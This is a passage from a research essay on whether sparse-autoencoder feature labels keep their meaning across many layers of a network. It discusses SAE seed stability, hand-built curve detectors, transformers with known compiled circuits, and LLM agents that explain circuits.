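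However, a link across ten layers will usually be less accurate than a link across one, so link quality is no longer fixed. One remedy is to replace some of the labels in the better links with wrong ones until every link scores the same on its own. Counting only links that an intervention confirms also helps, since Csordás and colleagues found that many late layers depend little on each other.

The labels need to be of equal quality across layers, as well as the SAEs. Researchers can choose the size and sparsity of each SAE so that substituting any one of them degrades the network's output by the same amount, but the quality of the labels may still differ. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language model trained to label SAE features. Its scores on Gemma-2-9B peaked before the middle of the network, then dipped on every measure at layer 20. In deeper layers, the labels still identified what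 activates a feature but became worse at describing its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the opposite trend with vocabulary projection, so the apparent effect of depth depends partly on how the labels are produced. A chain ending at layer 20 would appear to have accumulated error even if every link had preserved meaning perfectly.

An explainer might also write different labels because it has been told which layer a feature comes from. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested this on 100 prompts by removing the layer number or giving a false one. The first ten tokens of the description matched the original in 77.3% of positions when the number was removed and 75.2% when it was false, so the number made little difference. Withholding it would be an easy precaution, although the feature's direction may still reveal its approximate depth.

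The same study found that giving a feature the description of its most similar feature worked better when the search covered all layers than when it covered only the feature's own layer. This modestly supports the idea that labels can carry across layers. But a search over all layers also has many more candidates, which makes a close match more likely, so a fair comparison would use the same number of candidates in both searches.

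Randomly initialised networks are a further control. Heap and colleagues found that label scores can be about as high for a random network as for a trained one, and the forecasting test could share this weakness. If forecasts for a random network stay accurate over 20 layers, the test is measuring how long tokens remain recognisable, and only the trained network's advantage over the random one is evidence about learned meaning.

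Detecting rare mistakes takes many prompts, however short the chain is. Méloux and colleagues compiled sorting programs for sequences of 2 to 15 tokens into transformers, and paired each one with an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. That case is rarer in longer sequences, and the number of interventions needed for a 95% chance of detecting the mistake grew proportionally, at about 2.5 times the sequence length. The size of the transformer had no separate effect. By a similar calculation, if a label is wrong on 1% of prompts, it takes about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

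### Training the SAEs again

A chain through 20 layers relies on 20 SAEs, each of which would learn different features if trained from a different random seed. Labels may therefore differ between layers because of the SAEs rather than the network.

Training an SAE twice can greatly change its feature labels. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritise consistent features, lists pairs of matched features from two SAEs with a similarity score for their descriptions. In one pair, which scores 2 out of 10, the first feature responds to LaTeX and mathematical notation and the second to the start of code blocks in two programming languages. Other pairs score as high as 6, but several score 2 or 3.

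*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect. Li used two 12-layer image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different seeds in each setting. Li removed a feature and recorded how the network's output changed, then separately removed its match from another SAE and compared the two changes. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half as long as the first change.

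| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

The controls show that the passes are not due to chance. When the second SAE had fixed random decoder directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, and only one passed with SAEs trained on random data that had the same overall statistics as the real activity.

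The table doesn't establish that depth makes features more reproducible, because the SAEs at layer 6 also had far more features active per token (552, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11). The size of the SAE also affects the pass rate. In a preliminary setting, SAEs for DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features had a pass rate of 41%, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would attribute to depth a difference that comes partly from the SAEs.

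The last column is more encouraging than the pass rates. If each feature at layer 6 had an independent 12% chance of passing in each of the four other SAEs, only about 0.02% would pass in all four, but almost 8% did. The same features therefore tend to recur. A chain built from these stable features would be much more likely to survive retraining than one built from randomly chosen features, so researchers could plot the error curve separately for stable and unstable features.

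Similar directions again did not reliably predict whether two features would have the same final effect. At layer 6, 512 pairs agreed well in both their encoder and decoder directions, yet 208 of them failed. Comparing what the two features add to the activity gave 23 to 34 wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs in each setting, while comparing directions gave 57 to 86. The first method ranked the pairs less accurately where six layers followed (rank correlation 0.86) than where one did (0.98). Extra layers may therefore make it harder to tell from one layer whether two features will have the same final effect, although the SAEs also differed. Li added this comparison after scoring the main results.

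Li also tested whether features with the same effect keep the same name, the question that matters most for labels. The study named features after objects outlined in the photographs, and more than nine in ten sampled features got no name. Among the few pairs in which both features had a name, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed, so these names are too coarse to tell the two groups apart. Annotations of textures and parts of objects might work better.

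### Rebuilding curve detectors by hand

A stricter test of an explanation is to build something from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. They describe early layers that detect small oriented edges and later layers that combine these edges into lines and short curves, and then combine those into the curve detectors.

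The researchers wrote a small program to set the weights of an artificial network according to this account, without copying the trained weights. In his talk on circuits, Olah says they rebuilt hundreds of neurons over five layers. When they showed artificial curves to both networks, the handmade detectors responded approximately like the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

This is good evidence that meaning can survive a chain of several layers. The handmade network received pixels and built on its own intermediate results, so an error in its edge detectors could have spoiled its lines and then its curves. The researchers understood each layer accurately enough to prevent that. However, they had studied the neurons at each layer directly, so the case supports a chain in which every layer is labeled afresh, but doesn't show that inherited labels would have worked.

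Curves are also unusually easy to explain. The same description, rotated, covers many neurons, so the researchers could explain a circuit of about 50,000 parameters with a few rules. Edges and lines have simple geometric definitions that a programmer can turn into weights, but "legal argument" has no such definition. The handmade detectors also lacked the originals' robustness to colour and texture, so the explanation missed some of what the original neurons do. Olah's team reported that it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers, where the curve detectors are.

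### Transformers with a known algorithm

Researchers can also start with the right explanation and build a network to match it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, so the purpose of every component is known in advance. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collected 121 such programs with their transformers.

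Compiled transformers look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to carry out known algorithms, 85 of them from compiled programs. Their method rests on swapping activity between inputs:

1. Run both the compiled and the new network on one input, but give a matching component in each the activity it would have on another input.
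2. Train the new network to give the same output as the compiled one after the swap.
3. Swap components that should have no role in the task, and penalise any change in the output.

The third step stops the network from doing part of the work in components outside the known circuit. In the 16 main models, both kinds of swap gave the intended output every time on the validation data, and the weights resembled those from ordinary training. The known circuits may still be incomplete, because setting some components supposedly outside them to zero also affected the output. But zeroing is an unnatural disturbance, so these effects may be due more to the test than to the circuits.

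Building such networks remains difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more candidates, and only 8 passed its check. The researchers know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

Testing methods for locating circuits on models whose circuits are already known can reveal differences that other tests miss. Earlier work had found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. On the models from Gupta and colleagues, ACDC was clearly better.

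In favourable cases, a method can recover the exact circuit that theory predicts. *MINAR* (2026) studied a network that finds shortest paths, for which the smallest possible circuit should have ten parameters. All but one of its scoring methods found that circuit among 18,240 connections. On its own, the circuit performed about as well as the whole network, and removing it made the error enormous. But an explanation must also say what each component does.

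*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested that other half on 84 of the networks with known circuits. An AI agent received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It proposed a role for each component, tested it with interventions and revised it if the test failed. It then chose one of five role categories for each component, wrote a description and summarised the whole task.

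| Model behind the agent | Correct role category | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct summary of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Always choosing the most common category would be correct for 44% of components. Describing the components is a harder test, and a score of 0.59 means many descriptions were at best partly right, even though the agents started with the correct circuit. Part of the shortfall comes from the agents. GPT-5.4's code, for example, ran without error only 52% of the time.

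For three of the four models, the summary of the task scored higher than the descriptions of the components. But the summariser also saw examples of inputs and outputs, so it could work out that a network counts letters without understanding how. The two scores also use different scales. The higher score therefore doesn't show that errors cancel along the chain. Giving the summariser only the component descriptions would test whether a correct summary follows from them.

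These circuits have 1.94 components on average and at most ten, so the averages mostly describe very short chains. To measure accumulation directly, a researcher could use the same tools to compile programs that perform one kind of step (such as looking up each letter in a table) 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 times. Each link would then be about equally hard, the correct label at every layer would be known, and any rise in the error of inherited labels would come from the chain. The test would also reveal when a substitute skips steps, as the CLT did in the four-input toy network.

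### What small networks can tell us about large ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their networks won't give accurate results on the largest language models either. This is plausible, because their networks are small and perform only one task each. But a method can also fail because of how the networks were built. The researchers noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked, and suggest that this is why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

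Success on a built network would be weaker evidence than failure. Training gave each component a role that fits a line of a program, and nobody knows whether the components of a large language model have such neat roles. The built networks also have too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate SAEs on them. A test on these networks would therefore mostly miss absorbed features, unstable SAEs and overly broad labels, which are likely sources of error in a real chain. Labels that deteriorated over 20 identical steps in such a network would be a serious warning for larger models. If the labels stayed accurate, we would know that long chains can preserve meaning when the features are clean, but not how often large models have such features.

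Khan and colleagues also tested their agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. The agent explained 8 of the 10 components correctly when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 6 correctly and 3 partly when it used GPT-5.4. They judged these explanations against other researchers' published analysis of the circuit, which could be wrong and which Claude and GPT might have seen in training.
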